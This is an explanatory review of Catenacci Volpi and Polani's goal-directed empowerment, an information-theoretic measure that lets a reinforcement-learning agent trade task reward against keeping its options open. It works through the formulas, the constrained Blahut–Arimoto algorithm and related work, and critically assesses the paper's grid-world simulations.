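# Goal-directed empowerment: Catenacci Volpi and Polani on pursuing a task while keeping options open

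## Empowerment, and why it needed a goal

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent, such as a robot, an animal or a simulated character, has over its own future. It is measured in bits because it uses the mathematics of communication channels. An agent that acts to raise its empowerment moves to where it has the most options and tends to stay there. This is sensible when it has no task, but an agent that only keeps its options open may never do a task it is given. Pursuing only the task can instead leave the agent with no good way out if the task changes or something blocks its route.

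In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Nicola Catenacci Volpi and Daniel Polani tried to use one formula to make an agent pursue a task while keeping its options open. Both work at the University of Hertfordshire, where Polani had helped to invent empowerment fifteen years earlier. The paper appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* on 7 December 2020 but was not assigned to an issue until 2023, so some catalogues list it as Volpi and Polani (2023). Their idea is to compute empowerment only over ways of acting that are good enough, on average, for the task. This combines a standard model of tasks with the original definition of empowerment.

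### Tasks as Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models a task using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The states are the situations the agent can be in, and the actions are what it can do there. A transition probability P(s′ | a, s) gives the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Rewards are numbers the agent collects, and the designer uses them to specify the task. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action.

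A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and an optimal policy gives the highest expected return from every state. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy.

Suppose an agent in a grid receives a reward of −1 for every time step until it reaches the exit. If it is three moves away, its expected return under the optimal policy is −3. Stepping towards the exit also has an action value of −3. Standing still for one turn has an action value of −4, and stepping directly away has −5 because it leaves the agent four moves from the exit. These values don't account for how many options the agent keeps open, so an optimal agent will walk down a dead-end corridor to save a single step, however many other routes it gives up.

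### Empowerment as channel capacity

Empowerment dates from 2005, when Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv published two papers on it. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they were looking for a utility function that engineers would not have to redesign for each new task. They noticed the same striving in people who seek money, chimpanzees who seek rank, and players of the board game Othello who seek mobility, since a player with more available moves is usually better off. Their motto was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

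To turn the motto into a number, they treated the agent's actions as a message that the agent sends to itself through the world. The input to the channel is a sequence of h actions, where h is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the measure covers. The output is what the agent observes once the sequence has run. Catenacci Volpi and Polani assume that the agent sees the complete state of its world, so for them the output is simply the state after h steps. The h-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

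Eₕ(s) = max over P(aʰ | s) of I(Sₜ₊ₕ ; Aʰ | s)

Here Aʰ is the action sequence, Sₜ₊ₕ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals the difference between two entropies, H(S) − H(S | A). Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up when its actions are unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference is how much of the variation in outcomes the agent's choices account for.

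The mutual information depends on how often the agent would pick each sequence, so the definition takes the maximum over all possible distributions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates why with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If it picked all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be close to zero, even though the agent can choose between two states. The maximum is exactly 1 bit, reached when the agent picks the last action half the time.

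The sequences are "open-loop": the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and runs it without feedback. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that people make this simplification because treating each sequence as a single action with no inner structure makes the calculation far easier. They cite an example in which feedback raises empowerment, though they expected little difference in most settings. Even with this simplification, the work grows quickly with the horizon h. With five actions there are 5ʰ sequences to consider, or 3,125 at a horizon of five.

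A grid with no noise makes the numbers easy to check. The agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Without noise the actions settle the outcome completely, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. For a horizon of one step:

- In an open cell the five actions lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.
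- In a corner two of the moves hit walls and have the same effect as staying. Three outcomes remain, and empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.
- In a trap, where every action leaves the agent in place, there is one outcome and log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Suppose the agent is on a patch of ice and, whatever it does, slides to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put, each with probability one fifth. Five futures are possible, as many as in the open cell, so H(S) is again 2.32 bits. But knowing the action removes none of the uncertainty, so H(S | A) is also 2.32 bits and the empowerment is 0. Empowerment counts only the futures the agent can bring about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a television showing white noise. An agent that sought variety for its own sake would watch it forever, but the screen adds no empowerment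 unless the agent controls the pixels.

The agent must also be able to perceive what it changes. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box in an unbounded grid and computed five-step empowerment. An agent that could not see the box had an empowerment of log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits in every cell, the same as if there were no box. When the agent could see the box, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could tell apart the outcomes of pushing the box to different places.

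### How an agent climbs

Empowerment gives every state a score, and most work on it uses a greedy rule to turn these scores into behaviour. For each action it could take now, the agent predicts the next state and computes the empowerment there, averaging over the possible next states if the outcome is random. It then takes the action with the highest score, and repeats this until no neighbouring state scores higher.

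This rule is different from the distribution over action sequences that achieves the maximum in the definition. The agent uses that distribution only to compute the score and does not draw its actions from it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. Standing near the edge can raise an agent's empowerment, since jumping off is another option. The agent still doesn't jump, because at the bottom it would be broken or facing a long climb, and its empowerment would be low. If its footing is unreliable, it stays a little way back from the edge.

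The choice of horizon determines which places have high empowerment, and so where the agent goes. At one step, a cell in the middle of a tiny locked room has the same empowerment as a cell in an open field, because the walls are just out of range. With a horizon of 100 steps in a ten-by-ten maze, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all cells have the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. Useful horizons lie in between. In the maze of Klyubin and colleagues, cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, so a local calculation roughly located the center of the whole maze.

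### Balancing without a reward

The most striking results come from simulated machines that have to keep their balance. Jung and colleagues gave their agents a model of the physics and the greedy rule, but no reward. One machine was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in a single swing. Starting from the hanging position and looking three actions ahead, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth to build energy, brought it upright and held it there for the rest of the 20-second run. The pendulum followed nearly the same path as it did under a controller explicitly optimised to get it upright fast.

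A simulated bicycle was harder to control, with four state variables and a rule that any lean beyond 12 degrees counted as a fall. The agent kept it going for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and roll rates, and many of the failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. A two-link gymnast, which could apply force only at the hips, swung up into a handstand, but the researchers had to add a balancing action, designed with conventional control theory, to the agent's two crude pushes.

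Jung and colleagues also tested the pendulum with an agent that had to learn the physics while acting. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes, while R-MAX, a standard reward-based learning algorithm, needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the state space. The gap is partly due to the learning methods, because R-MAX filled in a grid cell by cell while the empowerment agent used a statistical model that generalises from few samples. R-MAX's final behaviour also scored somewhat better on the explicit objective.

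Tiomkin and colleagues explain that an upright pendulum has more empowerment than a hanging one because a small push easily sends it to either side, so small actions produce very different futures. A hanging pendulum resists every push and falls back towards the same place. The contrast is starker for the bicycle, because once it has fallen, no action changes anything and its empowerment is zero.

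These successes still depended on design choices, even though the agents were given no reward. Jung and colleagues picked the horizon for each machine informally, by finding the shortest one that worked. They set the amount of simulated noise by trial and error, and say they had no full analytical understanding of how these settings interact. They also point out that all their tasks are "survival-type", meaning that the agent has to stay away from a state in which it can do nothing. On such tasks, the most empowered state happens to be the one an engineer would choose as the goal.

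### When the goal lies elsewhere

A task's goal can easily differ from the state with the most empowerment. Jung and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that somebody wants to hold at a slant. Even if the motor could hold it there, an empowerment-maximising agent would head for the upright position. They grant that a slant is an odd goal. Mazes are a more ordinary case, because a goal can be in any cell, whatever the layout.

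Suppose the agent's charging socket is in a corner of the noiseless grid. The corner has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, a cell along the wall 2 bits and an open cell 2.32 bits, so a greedy agent next to the socket walks away from it into the open and stays there. It would not dock even if it computed empowerment perfectly. Salge and colleagues state that an empowerment-maximising algorithm will not seek out an externally desired state unless that state is highly empowered.

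Switching to a pure task policy solves the docking problem but loses the advantage of empowerment. A central position is a good guess for an agent that does not yet know its goal, because it keeps the expected distance to a randomly chosen target low. Catenacci Volpi and Polani see a similar benefit for an agent that does have a goal, if that goal may change often and without warning. They accept that staying empowered usually reduces immediate reward, and expect the agent to benefit when its next task arrives.

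Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) had already had to strike this balance in a physical robot. In a European project called CORBYS, they built a wheeled robot that followed a human co-worker around a room with obstacles. A stereo camera located the person and a laser scanner detected the obstacles. They trained a statistical model on recordings of the robot's driving to predict how wheel speeds changed its position. They then computed empowerment at regularly spaced points across the room. They counted a movement into an obstacle as no movement, so positions in corners and beside obstacles scored low and open floor scored high.

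With that map alone, the robot would have gone to the most open part of the room and stayed there. To make it follow the person, the team rescaled the map while the robot was running, giving higher values to positions closer to the person and setting everything within one metre of them to zero for safety. A simple grid search then led the robot from one high-scoring position to the next. In the path that Leu and colleagues illustrate, the robot went around the obstacles and stopped at the same distance from the person as it would have by staying directly behind, but with more room to continue. Salge and Polani add that it avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person because going through would have restricted its movement. The demonstration used one robot and included no success rates or comparison with a follower that ignored empowerment.

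Salge and Polani also note that the robot's following behaviour was hard-coded. The engineers combined the task with empowerment by multiplying the empowerment map by a distance factor, which works when the task is to be near somebody. This method doesn't carry over to a robot that has to fetch a tool or dock at a charger, and it gives no general way to work out how much empowerment a robot should give up to do its job better.

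## The definition and the algorithm

With goal-directed empowerment (GDE), a designer states how well the agent must do its task, and the formula gives the most empowerment that is still available. Catenacci Volpi and Polani get this by adding one condition to the original definition. They still look for the distribution over action sequences that carries the most information to the later state, but they consider only distributions whose average action value reaches a threshold:

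GDEₕ(s) = max over P(aʰ | s) of I(Sₜ₊ₕ ; Aʰ | s), subject to E[Q(s, Aʰ)] ≥ Q̄ₛ

Q̄ₛ is the threshold for state s, and E[Q(s, Aʰ)] is the action value averaged over all sequences, each weighted by its probability. If the threshold is very low, every distribution meets it and GDE equals ordinary empowerment. Raising the threshold removes distributions from the search, so GDE falls or stays the same.

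The condition applies only to the average value, so a distribution can include terrible sequences as long as better ones make up for them. The terrible ones still count as options. Ruling out every sequence below a certain value would require a different constraint.

Communication engineers know this as the problem of channel capacity under an input cost. A radio transmitter's symbols might use different amounts of power, while its battery limits the average. The engineer looks for the mix of symbols that carries the most information within that limit. In GDE, the symbols are action sequences, and the cost of a sequence is the task value it gives up. This match is useful because mutual information is a concave function of the input distribution and the constraint is linear, so an algorithm that climbs towards the maximum can't get stuck on a lower peak.

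### Computing it

The calculation needs a complete model of the task, including the transition probabilities and rewards. The agent plans with this model and does not learn.

1. **Solve the task.** Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a guess at the value of each state. It repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and next-state value, until the numbers stop changing. This gives the optimal action values.
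2. **Extend the values to sequences.** Q(s, aʰ) is the expected reward during the h steps plus the expected value of carrying on from wherever the agent ends up.
3. **Find the best distribution.** A modified version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard iterative method for computing channel capacity, starts by giving all sequences the same probability and then improves the distribution step by step.

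An example of the second step is the agent that is three moves from an exit and receives −1 for each time step. If it moves towards the exit twice, it receives −2 and has one move left, for a total of −3. If it moves towards the exit and back again, it receives −2 and still has three moves left, for a total of −5. If it moves away twice, the total is −7.

The update in the third step is:

P(aʰ) ← P(aʰ) · exp( I(aʰ) + µQ(s, aʰ) ) / Z

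Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. I(aʰ) is the information for a single sequence:

I(aʰ) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | aʰ, s) · log [ P(s′ | aʰ, s) / P(s′ | s) ]

The ratio compares where this sequence leads with where the agent would end up on average under the current distribution. I(aʰ) is large if the sequence leads to places the others rarely reach, and zero if its outcomes match the average. The update therefore moves probability towards sequences with distinctive outcomes, while the term µQ moves it towards sequences that are good for the task. After each round, the algorithm estimates GDE by averaging I(aʰ) over all sequences, and stops once two successive estimates are nearly equal.

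The trade-off parameter µ comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding the constraint to the objective with a weight. It works as an exchange rate: at the solution, raising the average action value by a small amount costs µ times that amount in information. How µ relates to the threshold depends on the case:

- If the distribution that maximises ordinary empowerment already meets the threshold, µ = 0 suffices and the task costs the agent no empowerment.
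- If it falls short, µ must be positive, and a numerical search finds the value at which the average just reaches the threshold.
- If the threshold is higher than the value of the best available sequence, no distribution can meet it and the problem has no solution.

In their experiments, Catenacci Volpi and Polani skip the numerical search and use one µ in every state, so the agent trades value for information at the same rate everywhere. The simulations therefore don't hold the average action value to a chosen level in each state, although the definition is written in terms of such a level. They considered setting each state's threshold a fixed distance from that state's average value, but rejected this because states differ so much that the resulting adjustments would be hard to compare.

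### An example with four actions

Suppose four actions lead without noise to four different states, and their action values are −4, −4, −6 and −6. The horizon is one step, so each sequence is a single action. I(a) is then −log P(a), which cancels the old probability in the update. The new probability is therefore proportional to exp(µQ), and the algorithm finds the answer in one round.

| µ | Probabilities | GDE (bits) | Average Q |
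|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | −5.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.81 | −4.50 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06 | 1.53 | −4.24 |
| very large | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

A designer who accepts an average of −5 can have the full 2 bits. Requiring −4.5 reduces this by about a fifth of a bit. Requiring −4 leaves only the choice between the two best actions. The distribution approaches this limit as µ grows but never reaches it. A threshold of −3.5 cannot be met because no action is worth that much.

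At µ = 1, the two poor actions together still have about 12% of the probability. They add more than half a bit to the GDE, which would be 1 bit with the good actions alone. If all four actions had a value of −4, the same µ would give an average of −4 and the full 2 bits. The same µ can therefore correspond to very different thresholds and losses of empowerment in different states.

These figures use natural logarithms in the update and convert the result to bits. The notation in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* is ambiguous, because one line of the derivation has a base-2 logarithm inside a power of e. With base-2 logarithms in the update, µ = 1 would give probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a GDE of 1.72 bits. Anyone reproducing the published simulations may therefore have to rescale µ by a factor of about 0.69.

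### From a score to a policy

Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out that an agent that greedily moves to states with higher GDE, as it might with ordinary empowerment, may not reach the goal. GDE reflects how many good enough options a state has, and a state far from the goal can have more of them than a state next to the goal.

Suppose an agent at a junction can step to X or Y. From X, four actions lead to four different states, and each action has a value of −3. From Y, one action leads to the goal and has a value of −1, while three others lead to different states and have a value of −3 each. With µ = 1, X has a GDE of 2 bits and Y has only 1.32 bits, because at Y most of the probability goes to the action that leads to the goal. An agent that moves to the state with the higher GDE therefore steps to X, although Y offers just as many actions and none is worse than those at X.

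To get an agent that pursues the task as well, Catenacci Volpi and Polani put the action values back into the score. The GDE policy rates each action by

Q_GDE(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [ R + Σ over aʰ of P*(aʰ | s′) · ( µQ(s′, aʰ) + I(aʰ) ) ]

and takes the action with the highest rating. The terms do the following work:

- P(s′ | s, a) averages over the states in which the action might land the agent.
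- R is the immediate reward for the move.
- P*(aʰ | s′) is the distribution that achieves the GDE of the next state. It weights the sequences the agent could run from there.
- µQ(s′, aʰ) is the task value of those sequences, multiplied by the trade-off parameter.
- I(aʰ) is the information for each sequence, and its weighted average is the GDE of the next state.

At the junction, with a reward of −1 for either step and information measured in nats, the rating is −2.61 for X and −1.66 for Y, so the GDE policy goes to Y. As with ordinary empowerment, the agent uses P* only to rate states and does not sample its actions from it.

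In the published formula, µ multiplies the future value but not the immediate reward R. This makes no difference if every move has the same immediate reward, because R then adds the same amount to every rating. If immediate rewards differ between moves, a very large µ would make those differences negligible, and the policy could depart from the task-optimal one.

The agent computes this formula only once, although it resembles a step of value iteration. Q_GDE never replaces the Q on the right-hand side, which remains the optimal action value for the task. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first tried to make the two consistent. They computed a GDE policy, calculated the action values of following it, used those values to compute a new GDE and a new policy, then repeated the process. It ended up oscillating, and they could not construct a self-consistent version.

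Separating the two values avoids the oscillation but weakens the threshold's guarantee. The optimal action value is calculated as if the agent will do the task perfectly once its h steps are over, but the real agent weighs the task against its options again at every step. The threshold therefore limits the loss only for an agent that becomes task-optimal after h steps, and the real agent can lose more. In some of the simulations with a low µ, it stops before the goal and stays there, even though every value in its calculation is based on it finishing the task.

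### Reward and empowerment in one recursion

A formulation published a year earlier does settle on consistent values. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, give the agent credit for both reward and information at every step:

V(s) = max over π and q of E[ αR(s, a) + β log( q(a | s′, s) / π(a | s) ) + γV(s′) ]

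Here α and β are the weights on reward and empowerment, and γ is a discount factor below 1, so later gains count for less. π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. q(a | s′, s) is the probability an observer would assign to a after seeing the agent go from s to s′. If the outcome reveals the action, q is higher than π and the logarithm is positive. If the outcome reveals nothing about the action, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information between the action and the next state, so the agent collects one-step empowerment along its path.

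The best π depends on q and the best q depends on π, so Leibfried and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop alternates between updating π and q, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and the outer loop updates the state values. They proved that each outer round shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to a unique solution, though more than one policy may achieve them.

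Two differences probably explain why this recursion converges when the self-consistent version of GDE did not. First, Leibfried and colleagues measure information on the policy that also collects the reward, so there is a single quantity to maximise, whereas GDE measures it on hypothetical sequences that the agent won't run. Second, they use a discount, which damps errors, and GDE's task values have none.

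The recursion has no threshold, so a designer can't specify a level of performance directly and has to find suitable weights instead. It also uses empowerment over only one action at a time. Even so, in a simulated grid with two rooms, adding up one-step empowerment gave the pattern that multi-step empowerment is meant to produce, with high values in the middle of each room and at the door between them, and low values at walls and a dead end.

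Leibfried and colleagues then replaced the exact calculation with neural networks and tested two algorithms in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One learned to maximise reward and empowerment together. The other learned empowerment separately and added it as a bonus to the reward of soft actor-critic (SAC), then a leading method for learning to control robots. They ran each algorithm ten times on eight tasks, using the weights α = 10 and β = 0.1, which they had chosen after trials on two of the tasks.

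Both algorithms improved faster than the existing methods at the start of the three pendulum tasks. The joint algorithm also learned faster early on with a four-legged "ant", and the bonus helped SAC with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the joint algorithm outperformed two older methods, PPO and DDPG, on all tasks except the hopper, but it was not consistently better than SAC. The bonus didn't always help SAC either. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that reward and empowerment partly conflict when a task rewards the agent for being in states with few options. Their main graphs plot the best score reached so far, which can't show a later decline, though they also published the ordinary scores.

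NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the work, published the reviews. One reviewer thought that empowerment added little to SAC or even made it worse, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply. Another doubted the benefit on single tasks and expected clearer gains if the agent had to move from one task to another. Catenacci Volpi and Polani also hoped GDE would help when the task changes, and they simulated a goal that changes partway through a run.

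An older method, described in *Empowered Skills* (Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), used the entropy of a robot's outcomes as a simpler stand-in for empowerment and added β times that entropy to the reward. The researchers first chose which outcomes mattered. In simulated table tennis, they chose where the returned ball landed. A standard algorithm, REPS, sent every ball to nearly the same spot and had an average reward of 18.1. With β = 100, the shots spread over much more of the table and the reward fell only to 17.4, though two of 50 sample shots missed the table. With β = 1,000, some balls hit the net and the reward dropped to 10.5.

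Catenacci Volpi and Polani note that outcome entropy is an exact substitute for empowerment only in a world without noise. In a noisy world, a robot would also score highly for variety it doesn't control, as on the patch of ice.

### The cost of looking further ahead

The number of action sequences grows as quickly with the horizon for GDE as for ordinary empowerment. With five actions, there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences at four steps, the longest horizon Catenacci Volpi and Polani used, and about 9.8 million at ten. The calculation also has to cover every state, so a 12 by 12 grid requires up to 90,000 sequences at four steps and 1.4 billion at ten, each with its own probabilities of ending in different cells. The updates go over all of them repeatedly, and the whole calculation starts again for each new µ.

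In a noiseless grid, many action sequences end in the same cell, and the algorithm needs only the most valuable sequence for each cell. Ten steps can take the agent to at most 221 cells. This simplification fails with noise, because two sequences aimed at the same cell can have different chances of reaching it. The recursion of Leibfried and colleagues avoids the growth in the number of sequences by considering only single actions, five per state in such a grid.

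Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that existing approximations of empowerment could help extend GDE to continuous and more complex settings. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), a later approximation, replaces the exact mutual information with a lower bound that is easier to optimise over short horizons, then uses several levels of control to cover exponentially longer ones. Its tests included a simulated ant with four levels of control. The method approximates ordinary empowerment, so using it for GDE would still require adding the constraint on action values.

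## What the grid-world simulations show

Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested GDE on five small grids. The agent can again move in four directions or stay where it is. Unless noted otherwise, a move takes the agent in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and to each side with a probability of 0.1. The agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal.

The agent has a complete model of the grid, which the algorithm requires, so none of the experiments involves learning. Each step subtracts one point, so an average action value of −8.4 means the expected number of remaining steps is a little over eight.

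### Trading options for speed

Catenacci Volpi and Polani varied the trade-off parameter µ on a 9 by 9 grid with a horizon of two steps. At µ = 0 the agent ignored the goal and moved to the most empowered cell nearby. Goal-directed empowerment (GDE) averaged 1.93 bits over all cells, which is the full empowerment available on this map. In an open grid without noise, an agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits, so walls and slips removed almost half. At µ = 0.25 the agent always reached the goal, but went through highly empowered cells where it could. At µ = 128 it followed the task-optimal policy, and GDE fell to zero in most cells. Four cells kept about 0.4 bits because the agent had more than one equally good way to continue from them.

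Catenacci Volpi and Polani also plotted GDE against regret, the expected reward lost by not following the task-optimal policy. Average regret was 1.78 at µ = 0, and both GDE and regret fell towards zero as µ rose. The definition of GDE guarantees that they fall together, so the curve confirms that the algorithm works but doesn't test a prediction. The curve's shape, which depends on the map, is more informative. They suggest using it to describe how much empowerment an agent must give up to reach each level of performance on a task.

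The regret figures describe the hypothetical action sequences used to compute GDE, not the agent's real behaviour. A regret of 1.78 means that an agent would arrive about 1.78 steps late if it drew two moves from the most empowering distribution and then headed straight for the goal. The real agent at µ = 0 settles in a well-connected cell and may never reach the goal, so it loses another point with every step. At µ = 0.25 the agent always reaches the goal, yet the published action values imply a regret of about 1.46, only a third of a step less than at µ = 0. Catenacci Volpi and Polani did not report how much reward the GDE policy itself collected on this map.

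In a 23 by 23 maze with three rooms, with µ = 1 and the same horizon, GDE was low along a straight band of cells through the middle of each room, on the way to the goal, and it fell further as the goal came closer. GDE is low in the band because an agent with the goal straight ahead has fewer fastest routes to choose from. In a grid without noise, if the goal is three cells north and three cells east, the agent can begin with two moves north, two moves east or one of each, and lose no time. It can therefore reach any of three cells in two steps, which gives 1.58 bits. If the goal is six cells due north, an agent restricted to the fastest route must begin with two moves north, so it can reach only one cell and has 0 bits. Cells beside walls also had low GDE, just as they have low ordinary empowerment.

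### Stopping at the tunnel

One experiment used a 12 by 12 grid and a horizon of four steps. The goal was at the edge, and the route through a narrow tunnel was considerably shorter than any other. At µ = 0.03 the agent walked to the tunnel entrance and stopped. At µ = 0.04 it went one cell inside and stopped. At µ = 0.17 it went through, and it reached the goal from every starting cell.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stopping as caution. They argue that a cautious agent avoids confined places because it can't leave them quickly if something unexpected happens. They also suggest that the agent behaves as if the current goal might be replaced, so it waits where it could pursue either that goal or a new one. On this reading, a higher µ corresponds to a stronger belief that the current goal is the real one.

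However, the tunnel contains no danger, the agent's model includes no chance that the goal will move, and the agent's action values already account for how often it will slip. The agent stops because it compares its current cell with the next one. Moving one cell closer to the goal saves about one step, which at µ = 0.03 is worth 0.03 nats, or roughly 0.04 bits. If GDE is lower in the next cell by more than that, the agent stays where it is. At µ = 0.17, a step is worth about a quarter of a bit, which is enough to get the agent through the tunnel.

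The agent also underestimates the penalty for waiting. Its action values are calculated as if it will soon start doing the task perfectly, so each pause counts as a one-step delay, however often it has paused before. At µ = 0.03, where the agent never finishes, the average action value was −14.61, as if it would finish in about 15 steps. But an agent that waits at the entrance for 100 steps has lost 100 points and is no closer to the goal. At µ = 0.17, where the agent always finishes, the average was −13.88, a difference of less than one step.

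With a fixed task and a fixed µ, an agent that stops at the tunnel fails to do its task. Catenacci Volpi and Polani justify this loss by the tasks that might come later. Waiting could make sense if new goals arrive often and finishing the current one is worth little. A designer might also want a robot to wait until somebody confirms the task, but this agent isn't waiting for information. Nothing it could observe at the entrance would make it go in, and only the designer can change that, by raising µ.

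### Moving the goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested that justification on an 18 by 18 grid, with µ = 0.03 and a horizon of three steps. The task-optimal agent again took the shortest route, through a tunnel. This time the GDE agent took a longer, more open route around the tunnel instead of entering it or stopping in front of it.

After five to eight steps, the goal jumped to a random cell. Neither agent had advance information about when it would move or where. The GDE agent then computed a new GDE policy for the new goal, and the optimal agent computed a new optimal policy. Catenacci Volpi and Polani measured each agent's return from the goal's jump until the agent reached the new goal, and averaged it over 10,000 simulations. They conclude that the GDE agent did no worse than the optimal agent and "might be slightly better". They show the averages in a bar chart and report no statistical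 test of the difference.

This is the only experiment that measures a benefit from keeping options open, and the benefit is small at best. The comparison also leaves out the detour's drawback, which is that the GDE agent arrives late when the goal stays where it is. The experiment had no such runs. Including the steps before the change would not fix this, because both agents had taken the same number of steps by then.

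Suppose the detour adds four steps when the goal stays put and saves half a step when it moves. The detour then reduces the average number of steps only if the goal moves in more than eight out of nine runs. These numbers are invented, but any argument for the detour requires real values for both, and an estimate of how often the goal moves.

The design may also hide part of the benefit. The GDE agent might have started from a better position after the change but lost time by taking another open route to the new goal. Switching both agents to the task-optimal policy at the change would have shown the benefit of the position alone. Catenacci Volpi and Polani also don't explain how they would score a run in which the GDE agent stopped short of the new goal, as it did on the 12 by 12 grid with the same µ.

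The optimal agent is a weak opponent here because it plans as if the goal will never move. A stronger one would include the possibility in its plan. If the goal moves once, with probability p at each step, the agent can use

V(s) = max over a of E[ R + (1 − p)V(s′) + pW(s′) ]

where V(s) is the value of the current state, R is the immediate reward and W(s′) is the average value of the next state over all possible new goals. This agent would take a detour exactly when the expected saving justified it. It needs an estimate of p, but the GDE agent needs a suitable µ, which is no easier to guess. Catenacci Volpi and Polani mention existing methods for planning with uncertain rewards and say that GDE isn't meant to solve such problems optimally. They did not run any of these methods for comparison.

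Catenacci Volpi and Polani also concede that simpler measures of how central a cell is could have similar effects. They argue that empowerment has an advantage in noisy places, since it counts only the outcomes the agent controls. The changed-goal experiment can't show this advantage, because every cell had the same chance of a slip.

### Noise and a late choice

One simulation used a 13 by 13 grid with two goals and a horizon of four steps. In most cells the agent slipped 1% of the time, but one goal lay behind noisy cells where the chance of a slip was 20%. The way to the other goal led through penalty cells, where the agent lost 1.5 points instead of 1.

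At µ = 10.2 the agent crossed the noisy cells, as the task-optimal policy did. At µ = 6.7 it went to the other goal and accepted a penalty. The optimal policy already accounts for the time that slips are likely to waste and still takes the noisy route, so the change at µ = 6.7 comes from the value that GDE places on control. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that GDE keeps ordinary empowerment's aversion to noise. If the two routes are equally long, choosing the penalty loses the agent less than half a point.

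On the way, both agents walked up a vertical strip of cells with high GDE, from which they could still reach either goal, and turned off only where they had to. Catenacci Volpi and Polani call this delayed commitment, although the agent's policy fixes the whole route in advance, apart from slips. Staying on the strip lets the agent change course easily if something happens on the way. Both goals stayed in place in this experiment, so it shows that the agent keeps the choice open but not that it benefits from doing so. The agent at µ = 10.2 also used the strip and chose the same goal as the optimal policy, which suggests that delaying the choice reduced performance little, if at all, on this map.

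### The right µ depends on the map

Nobody could have guessed the useful values of µ in advance. The table shows how much they varied.

| Grid | Horizon | µ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 2 | 0.25 | Reaches the goal through open cells |
| 12 by 12 | 4 | 0.03 | Stops at the tunnel |
| 12 by 12 | 4 | 0.17 | Reaches the goal from every cell |
| 18 by 18 | 3 | 0.03 | Goes around the tunnel |
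| 13 by 13 | 4 | 6.7 | Accepts a penalty to avoid noise |
| 13 by 13 | 4 | 10.2 | Crosses the noise, like the optimal policy |

With µ set to 0.03, the agent takes a sensible detour on one map but stops permanently on another. The value of µ that produces an interesting compromise on the 13 by 13 grid is more than 200 times as large.

µ sets how many bits a unit of task value is worth, so the agent switches routes roughly where µ times the difference in task value equals the difference in information. On the 13 by 13 grid, the routes' task values differ by only a fraction of a point, so µ has to be large before that difference matters. More reliable moves and a longer horizon also give the agent more bits to lose. Doubling all the rewards means halving µ to keep the same balance.

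A designer who set a performance threshold instead of µ would still have to try several values on each new map and watch what the agent does, because, as the tunnel shows, one can't tell from average action values whether the agent will finish.

### Options for which goal?

Raising µ also changes which options count. When µ is high enough, the only options that count are good ways of doing the present task. In the noiseless example with the goal to the north-east, the agent has 1.58 bits of GDE, but all three of its options lead north or east. If the next goal is in the south-west, those options are worthless. An agent could therefore have high GDE throughout its task and still be badly placed for the next one.

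Such options would help more if something blocked the agent's path than if its goal changed, because they give it other routes to the same goal. The simulations don't test this, since no wall appeared and no passage closed during a run. If the goal changed, the agent would need the broader options that count at a low µ, but at a low µ it may also stop before finishing its task. The 18 by 18 grid shows that the agent can keep these broader options and still finish, though only on one map with one starting point and one value of µ.

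### Later work on tools and groups

The Hertfordshire group later used empowerment in agents that learn. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi introduced object empowerment, which measures an agent's influence over a particular object. A simulated robot on a 10 by 10 grid had to move a can to a waste bin. It could push the can with its body, but the fastest solution, which took at least 15 steps, was to fetch a gripping tool first. The robot lost a point for every step until the can was in the bin, so the reward did not indicate that the tool was useful.

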